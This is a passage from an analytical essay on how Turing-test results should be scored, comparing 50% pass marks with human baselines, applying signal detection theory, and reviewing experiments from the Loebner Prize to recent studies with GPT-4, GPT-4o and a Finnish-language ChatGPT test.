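Spotting ELIZA takes little skill, so interrogators' success at it does not show that the experiment could detect a small difference, just as reading the top line of an eye chart doesn't prove that someone can read the bottom one. Jones and Bergen concede that a critic can always ask for a harder control. One such control would be a program that careful interrogators identify only 60% of the time, but the experiment would need many more games to show that they were doing better than chance.

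A 50% result also doesn't show that most interrogators were paying attention. ELIZA won 23% of its side-by-side games in the five-minute studies, as would happen if 46% of interrogators were guessing and the rest identified it correctly. With the same share guessing, if the attentive interrogators could pick the human over a better machine 60% of the time, the overall identification rate would be about 55%, which a small experiment might not distinguish from 50%.

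The true share of guessers was probably lower, because many people had reasons for choosing ELIZA as the human. Some found it too sarcastic or too rude to be an AI, and in the earlier online game some thought it "too bad" to be a current model. These interrogators were paying attention, but they were looking for the faults of a modern chatbot, which ELIZA does not have. The control is therefore hard to interpret. ELIZA may score high because interrogators are bored or because they have mistaken ideas about machines, and a low score shows only that most of them knew enough about machines to identify a sixty-year-old program.

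In the 2024 experiment, interrogators who judged GPT-4 to be human were 73% confident on average. People who knew they were clicking at random would presumably have given lower ratings. But an interrogator can be very sure of a bad clue, so confidence does not show that they had noticed anything useful.

### Does the comparison have to be side by side?

The 50% mark may have its full meaning only when the interrogator must choose between two witnesses. Restrepo Echavarría went further in a 2025 paper, concluding that no other format is a real Turing test. He also reported ten games in which the interrogator chatted with ChatGPT-4 and a human one after the other, then had to say which was which. Giunti quotes his conditions for a valid test. There must be an interrogator, a human and a machine, because "the need for comparison by the interrogator is essential". The machine passes if the interrogator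 can't reliably tell who is who, and fails if the interrogator can do so significantly more often than chance. By this standard, Jones and Bergen's experiments were not valid Turing tests, because the interrogator questioned only one witness.

Giunti answers that an interrogator who questions only one witness also makes a comparison. An interrogator who knows that the witness may be a person or a machine has to compare the replies with what each would be expected to write. After the games, the experimenter can also compare the machine's pass rate with the human baseline.

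Restrepo Echavarría finds little support in Turing's own writing. Turing described a one-witness version in 1952, and his 1950 paper also mentions the game "with the player B omitted", as Shah and colleagues point out. He says there that people already use this form, under the name of viva voce, an oral examination, to find out whether someone understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". The passage is about testing understanding and doesn't set rules for detecting machines, but Turing evidently saw some value in questioning a witness alone.

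Giunti's reply establishes that both formats involve comparison, but not whether comparing one witness with expectations works as well as comparing two witnesses directly. Jones and Bergen, who have used both formats, think the two support different conclusions. They say a machine that does well alone may be easy to mistake for a human, while one that reaches 50% beside a human is indistinguishable from a human. For the reasons above, the second claim is too strong unless it means indistinguishable to those interrogators.

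Shah and colleagues ran both formats at Bletchley Park on the same day to find out which is harder for the machine. Judges were wrong about the machine in 8 of 60 side-by-side games (13%) and 7 of 30 one-at-a-time games (23%), and the researchers concluded that side by side was the tougher test. But two of those seven judges had only said that they were unsure. Without them the second figure is 17%, and with so few games either gap could easily be luck. Another difference between the formats was that judges with two witnesses had to split the same five minutes between them. Side-by-side questioning may well be harder for the machine, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

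In his other reply, Giunti accepts 50% as the pass mark for side-by-side games but objects to treating it as the whole result. A machine that interrogators pick as the human in 450 of 1,000 games falls clearly short of the mark, and so does one they pick in 50. Under Restrepo Echavarría's rule, both get the same verdict, though the first has come close to human performance and the second has hardly fooled anyone.

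Thirty years earlier, Hayes and Ford had similarly complained that the imitation game can test only for complete success and can't measure progress towards it. That is true of the pass-or-fail verdict, but the tally of games behind it does show how close the machine came to passing.

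## What is the mark when each witness is questioned alone?

The 50% mark works when an interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side, because every vote for the machine is also a vote against the human. When the interrogator questions each witness alone, mistaking a machine for a person doesn't lower the human witnesses' scores, because they are in other games. This format therefore needs a different mark.

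### Two separate rates

In Giunti's model of this format, the verdict on a machine implies nothing about the verdict on a human, so a machine that scores 50% could be far behind people who score 95% or ahead of people who score 35%.

An interrogator who is guessing judges the machine and the human witnesses to be human at the same rate, but that rate is 50% only if the guesser says "human" half the time. A guesser who assumes that most strangers online are people might answer "human" four times in five, and both the machine and the human witnesses would then score 80%.

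The two rates are logically separate but tend to move together, because an interrogator who distrusts everyone will call fewer machines and fewer people human. An experimenter should therefore measure both with the same kind of interrogator under the same conditions, so that any extra suspicion lowers the mark as well as the machine's score.

### The human baseline as the pass mark

Under Giunti's general rule, which covers both formats, a machine passes if its pass rate, m, is at least as high as the human baseline, h. When the witnesses are questioned side by side, h is always 1 − m, so the machine passes if m is at least 50%. When each witness is questioned alone, h can't be calculated from m, so the experimenter has to measure it by running games with human witnesses.

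*The Meta-Turing Test* (Walsh, 2017) sets a far stricter mark. It proposes a game in which humans and machines all judge one another, and adds some rules that could also apply to the ordinary test. The machine needs 50% when witnesses are questioned side by side, as in Giunti's test. When each judge talks to only one witness, the machine passes only if no human judge identifies it as a machine.

Walsh's two marks are consistent with each other if judges always recognise people, because Giunti's criterion also requires 100% when h is 100%. But real judges often fail to recognise people. If each judge has a 67% chance of recognising a person, ten judges would all recognise them only about 2% of the time, so nearly every human witness would fail Walsh's test too. His rule also becomes harder to meet with each added judge.

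Walsh conceded that the rule might be too tough and suggested that 90% could be enough. He pointed out that even people had scored only 92% on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." But skill at such puzzles has no obvious connection with how often a judge recognises a person in a chat. In the main experiments with language models, human witnesses scored between 66% and 73%, so they would have fallen far short of a 90% mark.

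Jones and Bergen worried, like Sterrett, that the comparison may be unfair to machines, because only they have to deceive. The man-woman game avoids this problem, but they point out that its interrogators might not know that a machine could be playing, and might therefore question the witnesses less sharply. The complaint is reasonable if the test is a contest of skill, but people's advantage in being human is no reason to lower the mark if the test measures how human a machine seems.

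### What the experiments found

The largest one-at-a-time test so far was a public game. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 1.5 million people played it in its first month and made over 10 million guesses. Each player chatted for two minutes with either a bot or another player, then guessed which it was. They took turns writing messages of at most 100 characters, with 20 seconds for each, so a typical chat had only four or five messages from each side.

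The Israeli company AI21 Labs, which built the game, ran its bots on several language models, including GPT-4, and gave them different characters. One was Maria, a witty production worker from Rio de Janeiro who was bad at maths and never used capital letters. The company gave some bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and programmed some to leave the chat if a player was offensive.

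Players recognised other people 73% of the time and bots 60% of the time. The bots' pass rate was therefore 40%, below both 50% and the human baseline of 73%. Jannai and colleagues instead compared the players' overall accuracy, 68%, with the 70% that Turing had predicted for an average interrogator.

That comparison is weak, because Turing's figure is for a game with two witnesses and the 68% depends on how often players met a bot. The three percentages imply that about six in ten guesses were made about human partners. If nine in ten partners had been bots, the same players would have been right about 61% of the time.

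The 73% is not an ideal baseline either. Every player was both interrogator and witness, and players were free to pursue other goals, such as trying to pass as a bot. Jones and Bergen object that players had to spend part of their two minutes trying to show that they were human. Giunti also criticises the mixed roles and the short messages, and does not accept the game as a serious Turing test.

Jones and Bergen ran their first study on a public website that they advertised on social media. Each interrogator had up to five minutes with a single witness. The machines were ELIZA and 45 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that differed in their prompts and settings. The best prompt told GPT-4 that it was young and "kind of sassy", had heard about the game on TikTok and would not try very hard to convince anyone. GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of 855 games with this prompt, but in only 6% of games with the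 worst one.

GPT-4's best score did not differ significantly from 50%, but it was clearly below the 66% that human witnesses scored. Jones and Bergen called the human baseline the more stringent mark and concluded that the results were ambiguous.

In 2024, Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people through Prolific for a controlled experiment and randomly divided them into five groups. One group served as the human witnesses. The other four were interrogators, who questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person. Everyone played only one game, so nobody could learn from earlier rounds or tire of meeting machines.

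Interrogators called people human in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%. GPT-4 therefore met the 50% mark that Jones and Bergen had chosen in advance, but people scored significantly higher (p = 0.017, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the true rates were equal). Jones and Bergen had predicted this difference before the experiment, so by their definition a machine could pass even if interrogators called it human less often than they called people human.

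"People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test" defends the 50% mark by arguing that interrogators are no better than chance at identifying a machine that reaches it. This holds for the GPT-4 games alone, where interrogators were right 46% of the time. But if they had been guessing, they would have called people human as often as they called GPT-4 human, which was 54% of the time. They called people human 67% of the time. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, also meets the 50% mark, because interrogators called it human in exactly half its games.

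In a study published in 2025, Jones, Bergen and two co-authors repeated the experiment with undergraduates and gave GPT-4o the same prompt. GPT-4o exceeded both marks. The model and the interrogators had both changed since the first experiment, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the model.

| Experiment | Machine | Pass rate | Human baseline | Against 50% | Against the baseline |
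|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human or Not?* (2023) | Various bots | 40% | 73% | Below | Below |
| Jones and Bergen's first study | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | No significant difference | Below |
| Controlled experiment (2024) | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | Declared a pass | Below |
| Controlled experiment (2024) | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | Below | Below |
| Repeat with undergraduates (2025) | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | Above | Above |

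### Why people score so low

In all these experiments, interrogators mistook more than a quarter of the human witnesses for machines. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that people have come to expect good writing from machines, so a sensible sentence is no longer strong evidence that a witness is human.

Interrogators may also expect to meet machines. Visitors to Jones and Bergen's website sometimes played against several machines in a row because no other people were online, and their comments suggested that they began to assume the next witness would be a machine too. Jones and Bergen removed 2,104 of the 6,845 games for this reason. Some players probably still believed that few people were online, and others may have answered "AI" when in doubt because they hated the idea of being fooled.

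Other interrogators relied on bad clues. In the 2024 experiment, those who mistook a person for a machine most often said that the witness was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. One was 100% confident that a human witness was an AI because the replies were slow and the witness would not say where they grew up. In the earlier public study, interrogators who were more confident in their verdicts were more often right about machines, but not about people.

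The baseline also depends on how the human witnesses behave. In *Human or Not?*, partners recognised very polite players as human 69% of the time and rude or vulgar ones 87% of the time. Players who asked for things an AI would normally refuse to provide were recognised 85% of the time. Recruiting polite witnesses would therefore probably lower the baseline and make the test easier for the machine.

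People who pretend to be machines for fun may lower the baseline less than it seems. Versions of the phrase "As an AI language model" were among the most common in human players' messages, yet partners recognised 75% of the players who used them as human, slightly more than the overall 73%. The joke usually failed, perhaps because people had already seen it. The players most often mistaken for bots used a better method, reusing replies that real bots had given them.

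Lack of effort does not seem to be the main reason for the low scores either. Jones and Bergen paid the witnesses in the 2024 experiment and instructed them to persuade the interrogator that they were human. These witnesses scored 67%, almost the same as the unpaid public on the website.

The baselines in these experiments are close together, but they all come from a short period and from people with similar experience of chatbots. As that experience changes, the baseline could rise or fall. A standard mark of 70%, used in place of new human games, would then be no better than any other fixed number.

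### Sensitivity and bias

A machine's pass rate depends on how well interrogators can tell machines from people and on how readily they call any witness human. These can be measured separately with signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds.

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of someone looking down a foggy street and wondering whether a person is approaching. Footsteps, a trace of perfume and a vague outline combine into evidence. Its strength varies between occasions, even when the situation is the same, so an empty street will sometimes seem occupied. The observer decides that someone is there if the evidence is stronger than a chosen level, called the criterion.

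In a Turing test, each witness gives the interrogator a stronger or weaker impression of being human. People usually give stronger impressions than machines do, but the two groups overlap. The interrogator answers "human" whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance in standard deviations between the average impression people give and the average impression the machine gives. Bias is the interrogator's readiness to say "human", which increases as the criterion gets lower.

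The standard version of the theory assumes that both sets of impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that both curves are equally wide. This is the equal-variance assumption. It makes it possible to calculate d' from just two percentages, the human baseline and the machine's pass rate:

d' = z(human baseline) − z(machine's pass rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. About 67% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.44 standard deviations below its middle, so if interrogators call 67% of people human, the average impression of a person must be 0.44 standard deviations above the criterion. The 54% for GPT-4 puts the average impression of GPT-4 0.10 above the criterion. The difference, d', is 0.44 − 0.10, or about 0.34.

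ELIZA's 22% puts its average impression 0.77 below the criterion, which makes d' about 1.21. Interrogators were therefore about three and a half times as sensitive to the difference between ELIZA and a person as to that between GPT-4 and a person. Jones and Bergen did not publish these values, which are calculated from their rounded percentages. In their first study, they did calculate d' for individual interrogators to check whether some kinds of people were better at spotting machines.

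Since d' does not depend on the criterion, it can show what would happen if interrogators were equally perceptive but more suspicious or more trusting. These figures keep d' for GPT-4 at 0.34 and move only the criterion:

| Interrogators | Human baseline | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| More suspicious | 50% | 37% |
| As in the 2024 experiment | 67% | 54% |
| More trusting | 85% | 76% |

GPT-4 falls well short of 50% with suspicious interrogators and passes easily with trusting ones, although all of them are equally able to tell it from a human. It stays below the human baseline in every row. Under the equal-variance assumption, a machine reaches the baseline only if d' is zero or negative, so interrogators' readiness to say "human" cannot change Giunti's verdict.

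An experimenter could easily shift the criterion by accident. Landy explains that observers should demand stronger evidence for something they expect to be rare, and that people do adjust this way, though usually by less than they should. In the 2024 experiment, three of the four groups of interrogators questioned machines. If Jones and Bergen had told everyone that only about a quarter of the witnesses were people, interrogators would probably have answered "machine" more often, and GPT-4 could have dropped below 50% with the same replies.

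### Converting the results to a side-by-side test

The same theory predicts how well interrogators would do if they questioned both witnesses in one game. They would choose the witness who seemed more human, so they would not need a criterion for calling a witness "human". They would be right whenever the person seemed more human than the machine.

1. On average, the person's impression is stronger by d'.
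2. The difference between the two impressions varies from game to game. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and therefore a variance of 1. If they are independent, the variances add up to 2, and the standard deviation of the difference is √2, or about 1.41.
3. The chance that the difference favours the person is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

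For GPT-4, 0.34 divided by 1.41 is 0.24, and Φ(0.24) is about 0.60. If interrogators questioned a human and GPT-4 side by side, we would expect them to identify the human correctly about 60% of the time and pick GPT-4 about 40% of the time. The 54% that Jones and Bergen counted as a pass therefore corresponds to a fairly clear failure in the side-by-side format, where 50% is the right mark.

For ELIZA, 1.21 divided by 1.41 is 0.86, which gives an identification rate of about 80%, so ELIZA would win about 20% of its games. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that it won 23% in Jones and Bergen's later side-by-side study. The closeness of the two figures is encouraging, but the later study used different interrogators, and a match for one very weak program does not prove that the method works for strong ones.

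The same calculation puts all the experiments on one scale:

| Machine | Human baseline | Machine's pass rate | d' | Predicted side-by-side identification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots in *Human or Not?* | 73% | 40% | 0.87 | 73% |
| GPT-4, best prompt, first study | 66% | 49.7% | 0.42 | 62% |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 67% | 54% | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-3.5, 2024 | 67% | 50% | 0.44 | 62% |
| ELIZA, 2024 | 67% | 22% | 1.21 | 80% |
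| GPT-4o, undergraduates | 71% | 77% | −0.19 | 45% |

GPT-4o has a negative d' because interrogators called it human more often than they called people human. The bots in *Human or Not?* look slightly worse than before. The predicted rate for the kind of game Turing had in mind is 73%, just above his limit of 70%, although Jannai and colleagues thought their 68% partly confirmed his forecast.

These predictions are rough. The five groups in the 2024 experiment averaged only 100 people each, so the 60% figure could easily be off by five points even if every assumption behind it were correct.

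The equal-variance assumption may well be wrong. People differ in age, mood and sense of humour, while a machine with a single prompt has much the same persona in every game. The same 67% and 54% predict a side-by-side identification rate of about 64% if impressions of people vary twice as much as impressions of GPT-4, and about 54% if they vary half as much.

Unequal variance would also weaken the claim that bias cannot affect a comparison with the human baseline. Suppose people do vary twice as much as GPT-4, and interrogators become so trusting that they call 92% of people human. They would then call GPT-4 human about 98% of the time, because a few people seem odd enough to make even trusting interrogators suspicious, while GPT-4 almost never does. GPT-4 would then pass Giunti's test even though only the interrogators had changed. An experimenter could check for this by asking interrogators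 for confidence ratings, which show how the two rates would change under a stricter or looser criterion.

The 60% is probably too low when results from many interrogators are pooled, because the calculation assumes they all have the same criterion, and some people are much more suspicious than others. In a one-at-a-time test, these differences make the gap between machine and human look smaller. They should matter much less in a side-by-side test, where each interrogator compares two witnesses by the same personal standard. If interrogators' criteria vary as much as their impressions do, the prediction rises to about 63%.

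Laboratory results give another reason to be cautious about the factor of √2. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that experiments on detecting a signal confirm the factor, but that it sometimes fails when people have to tell two kinds of thing apart, as in a Turing test. Landy adds that people who choose between two options often favour one regardless of the evidence, as an interrogator might favour the witness on the left. The formula also doesn't account for differences in the conversation. An interrogator with two witnesses can ask both the same question and compare the answers, but has less time for each.

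## How can closeness to human performance be scored by degree?

Researchers have measured how close a machine comes to human performance by dividing its pass rate by a human one, subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones, or asking judges to rank the witnesses from least to most human. These methods can give conflicting results even when applied to the same games.

### Dividing by a human rate

Giunti calculates a machine's degree of humanness by dividing its pass rate by 50% in a side-by-side test, or by the human baseline in a one-at-a-time test. A machine that wins 30% of its side-by-side games scores 30/50, or 0.6. A machine that passes in 50% of its one-at-a-time games, against a human baseline of 75%, scores 50/75, or about 0.67.

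In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 scored 0.81, GPT-3.5 0.75 and ELIZA 0.33, which separates two near misses from a clear failure.

Eugene Goostman cannot be given a score because the human baseline from the Royal Society test is missing. Turing's forecast implies a level of six tenths of human performance in a side-by-side test. Eugene Goostman's 33% reached that level only if the judges recognised people as human no more than about 56% of the time.

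The ratio goes up when the machine plays better, but also when the people play worse. The bots in *Human or Not?* had a pass rate of 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.58 when compared with the very polite players (69%) and 0.46 when compared with the rude ones (87%).

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which an interrogator chats with two participants and must say which of them is a particular acquaintance. The team used a language model and ten years of one author's messages to build a system that imitates that author, and recruited the author's friends and colleagues as interrogators. The system won 7 of 20 rounds against the real author. It then took the author's place against a friend who was also imitating the author, and won 7 of 10. By Giunti's formula, it scores 0.7 against the author and 1.4 against the friend, presumably because the friend is less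 like the author than the author is. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the doubling may be partly luck, but a weaker opponent would also raise the score.

In a one-at-a-time test, the ratio also depends on how readily interrogators call anyone human. If its d' were held at 0.34, GPT-4 would score 0.74 with suspicious interrogators, who judge only half of the people to be human, and 0.89 with trusting interrogators, who judge 85% of them to be human. With extremely trusting interrogators, the rates for people and machines both approach 100%, so almost any machine scores close to 1.

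A high score can also mislead because it depends on which rates are compared. If interrogators call a machine human 90% of the time and people human 95% of the time, the ratio of those rates is about 0.95, but the machine is called a machine twice as often as people are (10% versus 5%). Giunti has a reason to divide the pass rates, since his criterion is about being judged human, but someone more interested in how often machines are detected could reasonably divide the other pair.

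The score can exceed 1. GPT-4o's 77% against a baseline of 71% gives 1.08. UC San Diego reports that interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human in 73% of its side-by-side games, which gives 1.46. The maximum score depends on the test format. A machine that wins every side-by-side game scores 2, but the maximum when interrogators judge one participant at a time is 1 divided by the human baseline, or about 1.5 for a baseline of 67%.

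The score is also imprecise when the experiment is small. In Restrepo Echavarría's ten games, interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 correctly nine times, which gives a degree of humanness of 0.2. Giunti calculates that, at the usual 5% significance level, this result is compatible with any score from 0.02 to 0.88.

### Dividing by 50 or by 70

If a machine wins 30% of its side-by-side games, the human witnesses win the other 70%. Giunti divides 30 by 50, which gives a score of 0.6. He could instead have divided by the human witnesses' actual rate, as he does in a one-at-a-time test, and the score would be 30/70, or 0.43.

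| Machine's pass rate | Divided by 50% | Divided by the human witnesses' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 73% | 1.46 | 2.70 |

In a one-at-a-time test, the human baseline measures both how the human witnesses did and how a person would have done in the machine's place. In a side-by-side test, these are different numbers. The witnesses scored 70% because they were competing against a weak machine, but a person in the machine's place would have won about half the time.

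Dividing by 50 is therefore more useful, because it gives the machine's wins as a fraction of the wins a person would have had. A score of 0.6 means six wins for every ten of a person's. Dividing by 70 compares the machine with its opponents, who beat it seven times for every three games it won. The choice of divisor matters for Giunti's defence of Turing's 30% as acceptable though not optimal play, because a score of 0.6 sounds acceptable, much more so than 0.43.

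Scores from the two formats don't match, even with Giunti's own divisors. ELIZA scores 0.33 when judged one at a time (22/67) but 0.46 in Jones and Bergen's side-by-side games (23/50), although it follows fixed rules and could not have improved between the experiments.

Some of the gap may come from luck or the change of interrogators, but the formula would produce a gap anyway. Based on ELIZA's one-at-a-time results, signal detection theory predicts that it would win about 20% of side-by-side games against the same people, for a score of 0.40. GPT-4's scores happen to be close in the two formats, at 0.81 measured one at a time and 0.80 predicted side by side. But with the more suspicious interrogators, its one-at-a-time score would have been 0.74, while the prediction would have stayed at 0.80. A new chatbot that scored 0.40 one at a time would look better or worse than ELIZA, depending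 on which of ELIZA's scores it was compared with.

### Right verdicts minus wrong ones

Sociologists developed a different score for studying people. According to *Expertise revisited I* (2016), the sociologist Harry Collins ran imitation games in the late 1980s to try to show that women are better than men at detecting men who pretend to be women, but he did not succeed. In 2004 he and Robert Evans began using the game to study interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk like a member of a group without sharing its practical experience. They started with color-blind people and people with perfect pitch. A color-blind person has spent a lifetime hearing other people talk about colors, and may be able to talk about them just as convincingly.

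A pass mark would be of little use in this research, because the aim is to compare groups to see which are harder to imitate. The identification ratio instead measures how well the interrogators did. It is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total number of verdicts. Its lowest value is −1, when every verdict is wrong.

Interrogators rate their confidence from 1 to 4. A verdict rated 1 ("Uncertain") counts as undecided, whichever witness the interrogator chose.

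If nobody is undecided, the identification ratio is 1 minus Giunti's side-by-side degree of humanness. A machine that wins 30 games out of 100 has a degree of humanness of 0.6, and its interrogators have an identification ratio of (70 − 30)/100, or 0.4. The two measures then contain the same information, but a higher identification ratio is a worse result for the machine.

An undecided verdict has the same effect as half a correct one, the average value of a guess. This keeps random guesses from adding noise to the result, but very different experiments can have the same ratio. With 50 right and 50 wrong verdicts, the ratio is 0, and all 100 interrogators thought they knew the answer. With 10 right, 10 wrong and 80 undecided, the ratio is also 0, but most interrogators realised that they couldn't tell.

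The ratio also depends on which verdicts the experimenter counts as undecided. Suppose 60 verdicts are right, 20 are wrong and 20 are undecided, for a ratio of 0.40. If 15 of the 20 hesitant interrogators had chosen the right witness and 5 the wrong one, counting their choices would raise the ratio to 0.50.

Negative values are easy to misread. Interrogators who are wrong every time must be noticing a real difference between the witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it, because if they couldn't tell the witnesses apart, they would sometimes be right by chance.

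### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finland, predicting before the test that interrogators would do better than chance. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Finns are also among Europe's heaviest users of AI, so they might recognize a chatbot. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as part of the Finnish majority.

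Sixty-six people signed up through Tampere University's participant database in May 2026, and 36 of them completed the experiment. Each interrogator typed a question, which went to another participant and to the model, and saw both answers at the same time. The interrogator then chose the human, rated their confidence and wrote down a reason. After at least three rounds, they gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Interrogators played about five rounds on average, and the games took between 30 and 100 minutes.

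When researchers write the model's persona, as Jones and Bergen did, their skill is hard to separate from the model's. Segersven and Henttonen instead described the experiment to ChatGPT and asked it to write a suitable prompt. The prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who studied or worked and was used to typing quickly on a phone. It specified short replies with some unfinished sentences and hesitations, and allowed the character to forget details or be slightly inconsistent. It ruled out lists, carefully balanced arguments and constant friendly approval.

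The researchers added one instruction, telling the model to make each reply about as long as the human witness's reply to the same question. This prevented interrogators from spotting the machine by its long answers, but it also gave the model information about its opponent that no human witness had. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that this may have helped the model, but don't know by how much.

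The model passed with an identification ratio of 0.03, based on the final verdicts. In the individual rounds, interrogators were right 66 times, wrong 70 times and undecided 42 times, a ratio of −0.02. The undecided share fell from 24% in the rounds to 8% at the end, but about half of the decided verdicts were correct in both cases. Interrogators therefore became more willing to decide without becoming noticeably more accurate.

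A pass in both languages doesn't show whether the model did as well in Finnish as models do in English. GPT-4.5's 73% in the American side-by-side games corresponds to an identification ratio of −0.46. The Finnish interrogators did considerably better, at 0.03, which fits Segersven and Henttonen's prediction that Finns would be harder to fool. The comparison is weak because the models, prompts and game lengths all differed, but the prediction has held up better than the pass suggests.

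### What the Finnish total hides

Segersven and Henttonen also used the reasons interrogators gave in each round to sort the 178 verdicts by kind of clue. The last column of the table is calculated from their rounded ratios.

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language: slang, grammar, typing errors | 58 | −0.35 | −20 |
| Personal life: memories, feelings, tastes | 73 | 0.14 | +10 |
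| Technical probing: known limits and habits of language models | 24 | 0.29 | +7 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Consistency with earlier replies | 9 | −0.11 | −1 |
| All verdicts | 178 | −0.02 | −4 |

Interrogators who judged by personal life or by technical signs were right more often than wrong, but those who judged by language were wrong often enough to cancel out the gains, so the total alone doesn't show that some interrogators had noticed something useful.

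Colloquial Finnish misled interrogators the most. They cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 rounds, and were right in only two, wrong in 15 and undecided in six. Segersven and Henttonen illustrate this mistake with a round in which the interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One witness suggested not worrying so much about what others think, and the other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator chose the first as the human because of a missing comma and a casual verb form.

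In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, because outsiders got the local way of speaking slightly wrong. But the model could write colloquial Finnish fluently, and its prompt told it to write casually, so interrogators who expected a machine to sound like a textbook were misled.

If they had performed at chance when judging by language, the overall ratio would have been about 0.09, which means being right roughly 55% of the time. Correcting the misconception would therefore not have revealed a strong ability to catch the machine. Technical probing looks more promising, with a ratio of 0.29, or about 64% right if undecided verdicts count as half.

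But the technical figure is based on 24 verdicts. One of the paper's tables lists it as significant, while the text gives a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 limit. The categories are also somewhat subjective, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the verdicts and settled the differences by discussion. The ratios also don't prove that a clue caused the result. An interrogator who finds nothing odd in the content of the witnesses' messages may judge by commas and slang instead, so verdicts based on language may come disproportionately from the hardest rounds.

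Interrogators had little sense of which clues were useful. Half of them began by judging language, the least useful clue. Those who at some point judged by personal life, one of the more useful clues, were less confident in their final verdict.

The useful clues may also differ between groups. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model got the slang and facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the Finnish test, questions about physical experience made no difference, although only 14 verdicts depended on them.

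### Ranking the entrants

The Loebner Prize used both a relative standard and a fixed one, so it could name a winner even when every entrant was poor. The International Herald Tribune (2001) described a yearly prize of $2,000 for the program the judges considered the most human, and a silver medal with $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges. A program that could also look and sound like a person would win a gold medal and $100,000.

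In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) describes the first contest, held in Boston in 1991, where he was a referee. The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass a real Turing test, so they restricted each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". Each of the ten judges ranked all the witnesses from least to most human, then drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. The program with the most human average rank won, and the line did not affect the result.

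Five of the ten judges placed the winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, on the human side of the line. This 50% pass rate did not amount to a tie with people, since on average the judges ranked both human witnesses above the program. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so a reply that made no sense could still seem to be on topic. Three judges mistook one of the human witnesses, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. She was answering questions about Shakespeare, and one of the three thought no human would know that much about him.

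The judges' rankings were more reliable than the line they drew between people and programs. The organisers had told judges that at least two of the witnesses were human, and equipment failures left exactly two. A judge who mistook one of these people for a machine therefore had to place a program on the human side to reach two. Shieber thinks this may account for one or two of the eight times judges took programs for people.

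Later contests changed the method. *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal* (2005) announced a contest with four programs, four people and four judges. Each judge questioned four pairs of one program and one person, and split 100 points between the two according to how human each seemed. Ties were not allowed, so one side had to get at least 51 points. A program's score was the number of pairs in which it beat the person, and two wins out of four would earn the silver medal.

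This is a side-by-side test with a 50% mark, but four games are too few to apply that mark reliably. A program that wins only 30% of its games in the long run has about a one in three chance of winning at least two of four. If all four entrants had that win rate and their results were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one would earn a silver medal.

The judges' points showed how close each program came to winning, but the scoring mostly ignored this. A program that lost by 49 to 51 scored zero, the same as one that lost by 1 to 99. The organisers used the points only to break ties, by converting them into ranks. To avoid tied ranks, they forbade judges to use the same split twice, so a judge who found all four programs equally unconvincing had to invent differences between them.

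TechNewsWorld's *AI Program Texts Its Way to Turing Test Award* covers the 18th contest, where the program Elbot persuaded three of 12 judges that it could be human. This was well short of half, so Elbot won the bronze medal as the best of five entrants.

Rankings are most useful when all the pass rates are zero. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) reports a contest in which four judges each questioned all four programs, paired with people, and identified the machine every time. Giunti's formula would give every program 0, but the average ranks separated them. Rosette won with an average rank of 1.5, where 1 is the best, followed by Zoe with 2.25, ChipVivant with 3 and Tutor with 3.25.

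A second panel of four schoolboys, who had ten minutes with each program, also identified every machine but ranked them in almost the reverse order. Tutor tied for first place with Zoe, and Rosette came last. With four judges on each panel, chance could easily have changed the order. The boys may also have had different ideas about what sounds human.

The published ranks also don't show how close any program came to a person. They add up to ten, as the numbers from 1 to 4 do, so they must compare the programs only with each other. Rosette would have had the same 1.5 whether it had been almost human or all four programs had been hopeless. Ranks from different years aren't comparable either, because each depends on which other programs entered.

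The test format can also change how programs rank. To choose the finalists in 2011, 12 staff and students read written answers to 20 fixed questions, such as how many letters there are in "banana", and voted for the most human ones. Of the nine programs they compared, Cleverbot came sixth and Eugene Goostman eighth. Both later did far better in live conversation, Cleverbot at its 2011 demonstration and Goostman at the Royal Society. They may have improved in the meantime, but changing the subject, which can help a program in conversation, is also little help with a fixed question like counting letters.

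### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

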